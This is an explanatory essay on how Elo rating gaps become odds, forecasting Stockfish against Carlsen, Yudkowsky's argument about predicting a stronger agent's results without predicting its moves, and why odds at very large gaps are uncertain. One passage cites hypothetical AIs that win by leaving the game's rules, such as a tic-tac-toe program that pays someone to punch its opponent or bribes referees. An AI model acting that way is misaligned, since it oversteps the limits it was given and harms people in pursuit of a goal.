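# Predicting outcomes when a much stronger AI system competes against humans

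## How playing strength is measured and turned into odds

Computer programs have played chess better than any human since the mid-2000s. If Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, played a match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, almost everyone who follows chess would bet on Stockfish, though almost none of them could say which moves would decide the match. People reason the same way about AI systems in general, expecting a system much stronger than its human opponents to beat them even if no one can describe how. Whether that inference is sound depends on what "stronger" means and how a difference in strength turns into a probability of winning, both of which chess players have quantified for decades.

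A contest has at least two sides, a goal for each side, and an outcome that determines how far each side achieved its goal. Chess is a simple case because the goals are exactly opposed and the two players split one point per game. A win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and a draw gives each player half a point. A forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, which for one player in a single chess game is a win, a draw or a loss.

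Any such forecast holds only under certain conditions. In chess, the most important is the time control, which is how much thinking time each player has. Lichess' *Titled Arena November '26* (2026), an online tournament for players with official titles, gave each side one minute for the whole game, as is typical of bullet chess. Blitz games take a few minutes a side, rapid games longer, and classical games hours. The starting position also matters. In an odds game, the stronger side starts with a handicap, such as a missing knight, rook or queen. Chess programs, usually called engines, play under all these conditions, and an engine's lead over a human may differ between games with one minute a side and games with two hours.

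### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system that most chess federations use. Each player has a single number, the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings, the rating gap, predicts the expected score, meaning the average number of points per game that a player should get against that opponent. In its most common form the rule is

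expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. Two equal players have a gap of zero and an expected score of 0.5 each. For larger gaps:

| Rating gap | Expected score, stronger player | Expected score, weaker player | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 10 to 1 |
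| 800 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 100 to 1 |

The odds are the stronger player's expected points divided by the weaker player's. Every extra 400 rating points between the players multiplies the odds by ten, and every extra 200 by the square root of ten, about 3.2, whatever the players' ratings. Adding rating gaps therefore multiplies the odds. If Ann is rated 200 points above Ben, and Ben 200 above Cleo, Ann's odds are about 3.2 to 1 against Ben and 10 to 1 against Cleo. Large changes in the odds are hard to see in expected scores close to 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the weaker player's expected points to a tenth of what they were.

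*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes a toy model that makes Elo's formula seem less arbitrary. Each player draws some quantity of random numbers, and whoever holds the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player who draws twice as many as their opponent wins two thirds of the time. In general, a player with *a* numbers beats a player with *b* numbers at odds of *a* to *b*. If a player's rating is defined as the logarithm of how many numbers they draw, scaled so that a tenfold increase adds 400 points, the result is Elo's formula.

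Jones brought up the toy model because it matched a result he had measured. He trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and found that a network with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two thirds of the games. He thought the match might be a coincidence, and his boards were small, at most nine cells by nine. The model is still a useful way to picture the stronger player as having more chances to find the better idea.

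The exact curve is partly a matter of convention. The US Chess Federation uses the curve above, while FIDE, the international federation, reads expected scores off a table, as Regan notes in the discussion below his essay *Depth of Satisficing* (2015). For ordinary rating gaps, the choice changes the expected score by a percentage point or two. It matters more at very large gaps, as do the formula's other weaknesses.

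### Expected score is not the chance of winning

Hex has no draws, so an expected score of 0.64 means a 64% chance of winning. In chess, a player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, so the same score can correspond to different chances of winning. At an expected score of 0.64, the chance of winning could be as high as 64%, if no games are drawn, or as low as 28%, if the weaker player draws 72% of the games and wins none.

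Engines come close to that lower limit. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, a running record of engine tests, reports 27,000 games that the January 2026 version of Stockfish played against other engines. Stockfish scored 64.0%, which is what a 100-point rating gap predicts. It won 8,937 games (33%), drew 16,705 (62%) and lost 1,358 (5%).

Between humans, the same rating gap produces a different mix of wins, draws and losses. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, collected 4.78 million games, mostly between strong human players, and found that at a gap of 100 points the higher-rated player won about 70% of the games that had a winner. If that player's overall score was the usual 64%, then about 30% of the games were draws and the lower-rated player won about 21%, compared with one in twenty for Stockfish's opponents, even though the Elo formula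 gives the same expected score in both cases. Draws also became more common in Acher and Esnault's data as ratings rose, from rare at low ratings to about half of all games among the strongest players.

A small difference in expected score can accompany a very lopsided record. Stockfish (2026) released version 19 of its chess engine on September 5, 2026 and reported a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. A 44-point gap means an expected score of only 0.56. But when the developers counted results in pairs of games, with each opening played twice and colors reversed, the new version won more than three times as many pairs as it lost. Anyone asking for odds therefore has to specify whether they mean the odds of winning a game, a pair or a match.

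### Where ratings come from

A rating is an estimate from past results. To update it, federations subtract the score the formula predicted from the player's actual score, multiply the difference by a constant called K, and add the result to the old rating. FIDE has long used a K of 10 for elite players, so a player with an expected score of 0.76 who draws loses 2.6 rating points. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Carlsen lost almost 20 rating points at one event in Budapest in late 2026. At K = 10, that means he scored about two game points fewer than his rating predicted. The loss left him at 2804 in December, his lowest rating since November 2010 and only 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura.

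The correction moves a wrong rating towards the right one, since a player whose rating is too low will keep scoring more than predicted. This can take a while, and some players improve faster than their ratings rise. FIDE (2026) recorded a gain of 297 points in one month for the Indian player Modipalli Deekshitha on its September 2026 list. If her new rating is right, a forecast using the old one would have understated her odds by a factor of more than five.

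A performance rating applies the same calculation to a single event and ignores earlier results. It is the rating at which a player's expected score would equal their actual score. At the 2025 Women's World Team Championship, Polina Shuvalova scored 9.5 points out of 10 for a performance rating of 2827, FIDE (2025) reported. Her official rating after the event was 2502, up 30 points. Ten games are not much evidence, and a player who scores 95% has usually been both good and lucky. A perfect score has no finite performance rating under this calculation, because no finite rating gap gives an expected score of exactly 1. If an engine wins all ten games of a match, the result therefore sets a rough lower limit on its lead but no upper limit.

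Chess engines are easier to rate than humans because they never tire and can play as many games as the hardware allows. CCRL (2026), a group that runs engines against one another and publishes the ratings, based its blitz list of May 16, 2026 on nearly two million games between 2,782 programs. Its software calculates all the ratings at once, choosing the set that best fits the results. The same data also show the effect of a small change in conditions, which side moves first. White, who moves first, scored 54.6% overall, which the formula converts into an advantage of about 32 rating points.

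So much data makes the ratings precise, with error margins of about ten points for the top engines. But they are precise only relative to the other engines on the list. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating in a group would not change any prediction, as Jones points out. For his Hex programs, he set perfect play at zero. Ratings have meaning only within a pool, a set of players connected by their games.

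*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows how much a program's rating can differ between two pools. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in shuffled positions. It is rated 3829 on the list for Chess324, a milder shuffle that leaves the kings and rooks on their usual squares. Ratings from the two lists aren't directly comparable, so the 264-point gap should not be read as a difference in strength. The size of a point also varies between lists. On the Chess324 list, Stockfish 18 scored 63.4% against opponents rated 72 points lower on average, while the standard formula predicts about 60%.

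All of this assumes that one number per player is enough to describe playing strength. Strength must then be transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C, by a margin that can be calculated from the other two. Jones calls this the central limitation of the Elo system and gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which the ratings contain no information. The problem is much smaller in chess, though cycles among players do occur in real games.

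### The forecast for Stockfish against Carlsen

CCRL's May blitz list for ordinary chess ranks Stockfish 17.1 first at 3792, which is 988 points above Carlsen's 2804. That gap gives odds of about 295 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. Carlsen's expected score is 0.0034 per game, or one point in every 296 games.

Subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's is not strictly valid, because Carlsen's comes from classical games against people, Stockfish's comes from blitz games against other programs, and hardly any games connect the two pools. Testers in Sweden calibrated their engine list with games against humans in 2000, but today's engines are hundreds of points stronger than the ones that played those games. Regan built a statistical model of the mistakes that people of different ratings make, and in 2015 he used it to estimate that even a perfect player would be rated somewhere below 3500 on the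 human scale. If so, part of Stockfish's 3792 rating is an artifact of the engine pool.

One way to see how much this matters is to repeat the calculation with each of the available numbers:

| Rating assumed for the engine | Basis | Gap to Carlsen | Carlsen's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3500 | Regan's upper limit for any player | 696 | 1 point in 56 games |
| 3792 | CCRL, blitz, Stockfish 17.1 | 988 | 1 point in 296 games |
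| 3829 | Banks, Chess324, Stockfish 18 | 1,025 | 1 point in 366 games |
| 4093 | Banks, Fischer random, Stockfish 18 | 1,289 | 1 point in 1,670 games |

The choice of human hardly matters, since replacing Carlsen with Caruana or Nakamura changes the odds by 7%. The engine version matters a little more, because version 19's gain of up to 44 points would lengthen the odds by 29% if it carried over in full. The choice of pool matters far more than either, with odds in the bottom row about thirty times as long as in the top row. The engine is predicted to win the match in every row, and would be even if the error were much larger, so that prediction deserves more confidence than the figure of 295 to 1.

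These numbers also don't show whether Carlsen could ever win a game. One point in 296 games could mean one win, or it could mean two draws and no wins however long the match went on. Draws are the better guess, given what is known about draws between strong players.

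## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Someone who knows nothing about chess could predict from the two players' ratings that Stockfish would beat Carlsen, and a grandmaster who had spent a week studying both sides' games would predict the same. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, asked what a person who makes this kind of forecast believes.

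Yudkowsky imagined a game between Garry Kasparov, world chess champion from 1985 to 2000, and Mr. G, a grandmaster who isn't in the running for the title. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so his best guess at either man's next move is whatever move looks best to him. He would guess the same move for both men in any given position, so believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change his forecast of any single move. But the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on final positions in which Kasparov has won. This forecast describes the final position very loosely, since Kasparov could win in an astronomical number of ways, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would still be evidence against the forecast.

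In Yudkowsky's other example, a local friend drives a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict which way the car will go at any intersection, but is confident of catching the flight. The forecast would be the same if the friend lived across town and took a completely different route. To make it, the passenger needs to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, knows the city and plans well enough to get there. Yudkowsky found this remarkable because people usually predict a physical system by working forward from its present state, whereas the passenger predicts the destination without predicting the route.

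### Vingean uncertainty and Vinge's Principle

The entry *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, defines the term as being less able to predict a stronger agent's actions while being more confident of the outcome it will bring about. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that extrapolation fails completely once minds greater than ours exist. The Arbital entry rejects that conclusion because a person who can't foresee a superior mind's actions may still know a good deal about their results.

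Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves when they built it.

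One reader of the entry objected that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true given enough time, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so checking three minutes of its calculation at one position a minute would take about 68,000 years. The principle is about prediction without machine aid, and a person who followed the program line by line would be running the same program very slowly.

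The argument also implies that the better a program learns to predict a stronger player, the better it should itself play. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested something close to this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million online games, then trained a neural network to predict those evaluations. The network plays whichever move has the highest predicted value, without searching through possible continuations. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, however, it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data was rated 2711. That 412-point gap corresponds to odds of about 11 to 1 in Stockfish's favor, and Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a perfect copy was still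 out of reach.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose an amateur is playing Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal move. Arbital describes a second opponent, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using those probabilities. In every position, the amateur's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. Yudkowsky described the same machine earlier in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue.

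RandomBlue is weaker than the amateur, because she plays the best move she can find and RandomBlue plays it only some of the time. If on each turn she puts a total probability of 5% on moves that look to her like blunders, RandomBlue will play about two of them in a 40-move game and will finish the game without one only 13% of the time. Someone who knows only the rules would put 5% on each of the 20 legal opening moves, and RandomBlue would then play at random.

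A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected to the claim that RandomBlue's Kasparov-based forerunner would make dreadful moves by chance, arguing that if the probabilities are accurate, the real player makes those moves just as often. The reader is right about the frequency, but the two opponents make the moves in different positions. For example, the amateur might think that a move giving up the queen has a 2% chance of winning by some line she can't find, and otherwise simply loses the queen. If we assume for simplicity that Deep Blue plays the move exactly when it works, she should expect Deep Blue to play it with probability 2%, and RandomBlue will also play it 2% of the time.

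If Deep Blue plays the move, the probability that it works rises from 2% to 100%, and the amateur has probably lost. If RandomBlue plays it, the probability stays at 2%, because a random choice doesn't depend on whether the move works, and she is almost certainly a queen ahead. Whether an unexpected move should worry her therefore depends on which program played it.

RandomBlue plays differently from Deep Blue because the amateur can't work out every line. If she could, she would know whether the queen sacrifice wins and would give it a probability of either 100% or 0%. A RandomBlue built from her probabilities would then play exactly as Deep Blue does. As it is, her probabilities for single moves leave out her knowledge that Deep Blue chooses its moves for their effect on the result.

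Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, built something like a real RandomBlue, though for another purpose. They trained one neural network to predict the move Stockfish 16 would play and another to predict several moves and positions ahead. Both networks always play their top prediction, whereas RandomBlue would sample its moves at random. Random sampling would probably make them even weaker.

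| Player | Share of Stockfish's moves it predicts | Rating in the same tournament | Stockfish's odds against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network predicting the next move | 36.6% | 1467 | 1,135 to 1 |
| Network predicting several moves ahead | 48.7% | 1995 | 54 to 1 |
| Stockfish 16 | 100% | 2689 | even |

The odds come from applying the Elo formula to Ye and colleagues' ratings. A program that correctly guessed nearly half of Stockfish's moves still fell far short of Stockfish's results.

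How an observer should interpret a surprising move also depends on the observer's own skill. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares chess engines from 1985 and 2015. A decent amateur could beat the 1985 engine and might notice that it moved its queen too often, so a strange queen move could just be a bad habit. The same amateur can't explain a strange move by the 2015 engine that way, and should assume that it is better than it looks. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, even modern engines are not so strong that grandmasters must assume every apparent mistake is a good move, and an expert with hours to think may really have found a better one.

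### The premises behind the forecast

The inference from greater strength to victory needs four premises:

1. The agent's goal is known.
2. It is better than its opponent at reaching that goal in this domain.
3. The domain leaves room for better play.
4. A win is reachable from the starting position.

Predicting that the more intelligent player will win assumes that it wants to win. In apriiori's short story *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), an alien describes a society that copied chess tournaments from humans but admires the most interesting strategy. One of its most famous players picks every move by the digits of π. No human could do this mentally, but the player would probably lose to a beginner.

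An agent also has to be good at the particular task, and general ability may not be enough. Suppose Kasparov were driving a passenger to the airport on his first visit to a city, without a map. He is probably a better planner than the passenger's local friend, but the passenger would be wiser to ride with the friend. Yudkowsky describes the friend's knowledge of the city as a relation between the friend and the city, so the friend's confident driving at home is weak evidence of how well the friend would find the way somewhere else.

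Tic-tac-toe has a low skill ceiling, the level beyond which better play no longer improves results. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because that human plays perfectly too. Even a superintelligence would therefore have an expected score of 0.5 against a competent human.

Anyone who argues that a contest has a low ceiling also has to show that the players will keep to the rules. Arbital gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a physical game of chess that no chess engine considers, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and switching pieces when nobody is looking. A domain is rich if people can neither search through all the best strategies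 nor rule out particular outcomes. The entry *Rich domain* ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than Go played strictly by the rules.

Finally, Stockfish's extra skill can't produce a win if it has only a king against a full set of pieces. No sequence of legal moves lets a lone king give checkmate, and if the opponent runs out of time, the rules make the game a draw. Stockfish might get a lucky draw if a beginner stalemates it, but to win, it would have to persuade the beginner to resign, which takes a skill other than playing chess.

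Most positions are less clear-cut than that. Nearly all experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, in which case even Stockfish can win from the normal starting position only if its opponent makes a mistake. Whether a win is reachable therefore depends on the mistakes this particular opponent will make. The same applies to odds games, where the stronger side needs its opponent to make larger mistakes.

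### Pinballs, coins and thermostats

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* disputed whether Yudkowsky's examples were special. One wrote that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but everybody knows that gravity, which has no intelligence, will bring it to the hole at the bottom. Similarly, nobody can predict a single flip of a fair coin, but 1,000 flips will produce between 469 and 531 heads 95% of the time.

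Another reader replied that in these cases the probabilities of the individual steps are enough to predict the outcome. Someone who knows how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at each bumper can work out where it will end up, and someone who knows that a coin is fair can calculate the spread of heads. Move probabilities are not enough to predict the result of Kasparov's game, because an observer would assign the same probabilities to RandomBlue's moves but expect the opposite result. The observer also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

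The ball and the driver also differ when something blocks their way. A ball that would have to roll uphill to reach the hole gets stuck, while a driver who meets a closed road goes back and takes another route. The pinball therefore shows that a process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable end without being intelligent, but it does not weaken a forecast that starts from evidence of skill.

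A commenter named Richard thought that Yudkowsky needed to learn control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity at a target. With a thermostat set to 20°C, Richard can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but he can't predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He saw nothing mysterious in this, since the thermostat varies the heating to keep the temperature constant, and he thought the drive to the airport and Kasparov's game worked the same way.

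Another reader replied that this was Yudkowsky's own point, and the two accounts do give the same reason why the forecast works. But in an ordinary room, nothing works against the thermostat. If a heater set to 24°C and an air conditioner set to 18°C run in the same room, knowing both targets is not enough to predict the temperature. The forecaster also has to know which machine is more powerful, and that comparison is the difficult part of forecasting a contest.

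Richard's more serious objection was that the Kasparov forecast contains no insight into intelligence. Kasparov has a record of beating ordinary grandmasters, so people who know that record expect him to do it again. His objection is largely correct for the match between Stockfish and Carlsen, because that forecast used little besides ratings, which summarize past results.

People also make this kind of forecast where no such record exists. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines all the world's grandmasters cooperating against AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and agreeing on one move a day. Nobody has held such a match, but the writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. That may well be a good bet, but it depends on a judgment about how much a committee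 with a day per move could improve on its best member, and AlphaZero's results against other programs don't settle that.

Understanding how an agent works can partly make up for a missing track record. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win because they had written the procedure it used to choose moves, but they could not tell from the code that it was better than Kasparov. It lost its first match against him in 1996 by 4 points to 2, and an improved version won the 1997 rematch by 3½ to 2½. When an AI has no record against people in some domain, the claim that it is stronger than they are needs separate evidence, and Richard's objection has the most force here.

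### Judging players far above one's own level

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a short story about a man who can't tell how much better other chess players are than he is. Mr. Humman belongs to a chess club in a Washington State town and considers himself one of its "top-tier" players, although a Mr. Neumann used to beat him regularly. When an International Master named Assi visits the town, Humman thinks he has a 40% chance of beating him.

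A young woman named Tessa points out that Assi's title corresponds to a rating of 2400 or more, and that Humman would need a rating of about 2330 to have a 40% chance, but his is far lower. She offers him a bet at three to one, which he declines. Someone who really had a 40% chance should stake a fifth of his money at those odds, according to the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets.

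Assi beats Humman while playing two other opponents and editing an essay. Humman attributes his loss partly to luck, since he noticed no danger until he lost his last rook. He admits that Assi is faster, which anyone can see, but he can't see that Assi's moves are better, because he would have to be a stronger player to notice what they prepared or prevented. He recognized every rule and tactic Assi used, so he concludes that Assi knows nothing he doesn't. In his 2008 example, Yudkowsky couldn't tell Kasparov's moves from Mr. G's either, but unlike Humman, he trusted the results of games over his own impression of the moves.

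Humman then says that no machine could be smarter than a human, because humans have language and abstract thought and there is nothing more to acquire. Tessa, who is reading a book that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, answers that such arguments would also prove that a human can't be smarter than a squirrel.

Several readers found Humman a caricature, and one said that no informed person in the debate about AI risk reasons like him. Another reader pointed to Kasparov, who still believed in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, and who lost to one eight years later. Kasparov was the best player in the world, and even he could not tell from his own play how much better it was possible to play. The story makes a good case that people underestimate the room for improvement in chess, but it can't show how much room there is elsewhere. In tic-tac-toe, Humman's theory would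 be correct, because a player who has learned the basics has nothing left to learn.

Humman also argues that one number can't describe a chess player, since everyone is stronger in some respects and weaker in others. Tessa replies by imagining an arrow for every possible position, showing whether Neumann or Humman would probably play the better move, and by how much. She says that perhaps 90% of the arrows point to Neumann, and that this is why ratings predict results so well.

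One reader agreed that the ratings are meaningful but called that explanation bogus. Tessa assumes that one move is simply better than another, which is part of what Humman denies. He could answer that a knight move might be good against cautious players and bad against tacticians, just as rock beats scissors but loses to paper, in which case her arrows would have no fixed direction.

Others defended her with Zermelo's theorem, which implies that every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. A move that turns a win into a draw is therefore worse than one that keeps the win, whoever the opponent is. This gives her arrows a direction but very little length, because it sorts moves into only a few grades. It is also little help in predicting results against real people. One reader imagined two programs that never make a theoretical mistake. One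 picks the moves that humans find hardest to answer and beats everyone, while the other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the second program would draw with grandmasters and beginners alike, and have a beginner's rating.

apriiori, whose story is a reply to Yudkowsky's, goes further and argues that a theoretically losing move can be the better choice. The winning move might start a long line that begins with a queen sacrifice and that the player will probably get wrong, while the refutation of the losing move might be too deep for any human to find. Top players already do something milder when they choose an opening that an engine scores as slightly worse because they expect the opponent to be unprepared for it.

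These criticisms weaken Tessa's explanation much more than her forecast. apriiori agrees that ratings mostly work. Earlier in the story, Tessa makes a better argument that doesn't rely on the quality of moves. She points out that results between chess players are mostly transitive, though they didn't have to be.

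## Where very large rating gaps stop giving reliable odds

The gap between Stockfish and Carlsen is about a thousand rating points, and people sometimes calculate odds for gaps more than twice as large. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100, took Stockfish 14's as 3549, and calculated a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning a game. The Elo formula gives that figure for a gap of 2,449 points, though strictly it is an expected score, not a chance of winning. titotal called such estimates crude for very large differences in skill and thought the real chance was probably much lower, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish.

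Nobody could confirm the figure by playing. A player who loses *n* games in a row has shown, with 95% confidence, only that their chance of scoring in a game is below about 3/*n*. To lower that limit to 1 in 1.3 million, titotal would have to lose nearly four million games in a row, which at ten minutes a game would take 76 years without a break. The figure is extrapolated from other players' games, so it is only as reliable as each rating comparison linking an amateur to an engine.

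### From an amateur to an engine

The 2,449 points are about six steps of 400, and each step multiplies the odds by ten. The lower steps are based on plenty of data, because players rated 1100 often meet players rated 1500, who often meet players rated 1900. titotal also put their chance against Carlsen, then rated 2853, at 1 in 24,000. That estimate is already an extrapolation, since amateurs at this level almost never play a world champion in a rated game. The last 696 points, from Carlsen to Stockfish, multiply the odds by another 55 and come almost entirely from games between computers.

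In *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess program trained by reinforcement learning, Matthew Lai warned that there were too few games between humans and engines to relate their rating scales accurately. The situation has probably not improved since, because few people want to play rated games they are certain to lose.

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations had a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans and a rating of 2299 when it played only bots. Against an opponent with a fixed rating, that 596-point difference changes the predicted odds by a factor of 31. The ratings may differ because most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings are not comparable. If so, the difference between a bot's rating and a human's can misstate their relative strength by hundreds of points.

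Ruoss and colleagues also suggested that humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network a chance to fail to convert a winning position. They suggested that bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do. If so, no single rating would predict the network's results against both humans and bots.

The time control adds a smaller uncertainty. Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026 on CCRL's list for slower games (40 moves in 15 minutes), according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). That is 140 points below the top rating on the May blitz list, enough to change the odds against any given human by a factor of 2.2.

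### Predicted and actual scores at large gaps

Games between humans provide enough data to check predictions at rating gaps of up to about 900 points. The chess statistician Jeff Sonas did this with 1.54 million games, nearly all those that FIDE rated between October 2007 and August 2010. FIDE then counted any gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so it never predicted a score above 92% for the favorite. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) shows that favorites who were 700 to 900 points ahead scored between 98% and 100%. Sonas saw some evidence that the score levels off near 99% once the gap passes 800 points. If it does, the odds never get much longer than 99 to 1, while the Elo formula gives 316 to 1 at a gap of 1,000.

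At smaller gaps, the favorites did worse than predicted. Players 240 points ahead should have scored 80% but scored about 76%. Sonas fit the whole curve well by dropping the 400-point rule and multiplying every gap by five sixths. That correction makes little difference to ordinary forecasts, but it reduces titotal's gap to 2,041 points and changes their odds by a factor of ten, to about 1 in 130,000.

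The right correction for a game against an engine could well be different. A reader of Sonas's article suggested that the 400-point rule might itself have widened the rating gaps, because strong players gained points whenever they scored above 92% against much weaker opponents and so gradually became overrated. If so, the factor of five sixths is a side effect of FIDE's rule, and there is no reason to expect it to apply to an engine list that never used the rule.

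FIDE dropped the 400-point rule for players rated 2650 and above on October 1, 2025, to stop them from collecting points by beating amateurs. Its table now predicts a score of 100% for a grandmaster 750 points ahead. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports Sonas's earlier check of such games. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated from 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000, or 96.5%.

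The underdogs therefore took seven points. The standard formula predicts 2.6 points for them at a gap of 750, and at most 6.1 if every game was at the smallest possible gap, just over 600. With so few points, a couple of lucky wins would account for much of the difference. Still, a grandmaster with the typical record of 12.5 points from 13 games would have gained about five rating points under the old rule and would lose about five under the new one. Sonas thought a limit of 500 or 600 points would have matched actual results better than either rule.

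Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compared 2.1 million games between humans rated at least 2000 with nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. Human underdogs did better than the Elo formula predicts, while engine underdogs did worse. Berg's model gives a 2400-rated human with White an expected score of about 15% against Carlsen, then rated 2872, compared with 6% under the formula. Part of the difference comes from having the first move. Berg warned that his model may be less accurate at Carlsen's level.

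Berg's data contain no games between humans and engines, so it is unclear how to correct the forecast for such a game. The estimate of 1 in 1.3 million is too pessimistic for the amateur if the human pattern applies, and too optimistic if the engine pattern applies.

### Upsets and what causes them

Players sometimes beat opponents rated 800 to 1,000 points higher. Acher and Esnault list three upsets from their dataset of 4.78 million games, including a win by a player rated 2018 over the former world champion Viswanathan Anand. *How To Score A Chess Upset*, an article on Chess.com, describes a tournament game in which Anthony Morel, rated 1702, beat the French grandmaster Romain Edouard. The upset with the largest gap happened at a 1978 tournament in Chicago, which the tournament's director recalled in *recalling chess miracle* (2012).

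| Winner's rating | Loser's rating | Gap | Winner's expected score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1272 | 2315 | 1,043 | 1 point in 406 games | *recalling chess miracle* |
| 1551 | 2573 | 1,022 | 1 point in 360 games | Acher and Esnault |
| 1702 | 2611 | 909 | 1 point in 188 games | *How To Score A Chess Upset* |
| 1833 | 2710 | 877 | 1 point in 157 games | Acher and Esnault |
| 2018 | 2794 | 776 | 1 point in 88 games | Acher and Esnault |

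These games don't refute the formula. A 1-in-400 result will eventually happen if enough people play, and people write about upsets and forget the hundreds of routine losses. Nobody can calculate how often upsets happen from this list without knowing how many games were played at each gap. Acher and Esnault also don't give the conditions of their three games. Grandmasters often play exhibitions against many amateurs at once, and an upset in that setting would be much less surprising.

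In the better-documented upsets, the gap in strength often seems to have been smaller than the gap in ratings. The winner in Chicago, a junior named Mario Spinosa, was improving rapidly when the US federation's published ratings lagged several months behind. In a US Chess forum thread titled *Last weekend I saw the largest upset I have witnessed*, a tournament director recalled an adult newcomer who was rattled by the clock at his first event. He lost to weak players and came out with a very low rating, then scored two upsets of about 1,000 points at his second event.

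The favorite can also play unusually badly. titotal remarked that their own chances against Carlsen would depend less on ratings than on whether Carlsen was drunk. Edouard chose a rare move early in the game, probably hoping to surprise Morel, and soon had a lost position. *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (Kaehler, 2026) reports that grandmaster Andrey Esipenko missed several powerful attacking chances against a young Thai player and lost.

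At extreme rating gaps, the amateur's chance of winning depends more on accidents than on skill. Suppose that in one game in 10,000 the engine crashes, its operator enters the wrong move, or a bug makes it give away its queen, and that the amateur then wins. Adding this to the 1 in 1.3 million from the formula gives the amateur a chance of about 1 in 9,900. If the engine gains another 400 points, the chance from the formula falls to a tenth of what it was, but the total only falls to about 1 in 10,000. Further rating gains would barely change the odds, because nearly all of the amateur's remaining chance comes from these failures.

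The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and titotal evidently thought bugs in Stockfish were much rarer than that. But chess programs do have such faults. Ruoss and colleagues found that their network sometimes failed to win overwhelmingly winning positions. It rated several moves as equally certain to win and switched between plans, which led to draws and could lead to losses. They fixed this by having Stockfish confirm that the position was winning and choose among the network's top moves. A forecaster who knew only the network's rating could not have estimated how often it would fail to win such positions.

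### Perfect play as a limit

A player's odds also stop growing when it can't play any better. Jones could measure this in Hex because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine cells by nine. Each of his networks started at the level of random play, improved steeply as he increased the computing power for training, and then leveled off. On the steep part, the best networks gained about 500 rating points for every tenfold increase in computing power. The very best broke even with MoHex, so further training could not have improved their results.

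The 500-point rule gives the wrong odds for networks that already play perfectly. If one perfect network had a thousand times as much training as another, the rule would rate it 1,500 points higher and make it the favorite at about 5,600 to 1. In fact each would win half of the games, because the first player can always force a win in Hex and Jones had each network move first in half of them.

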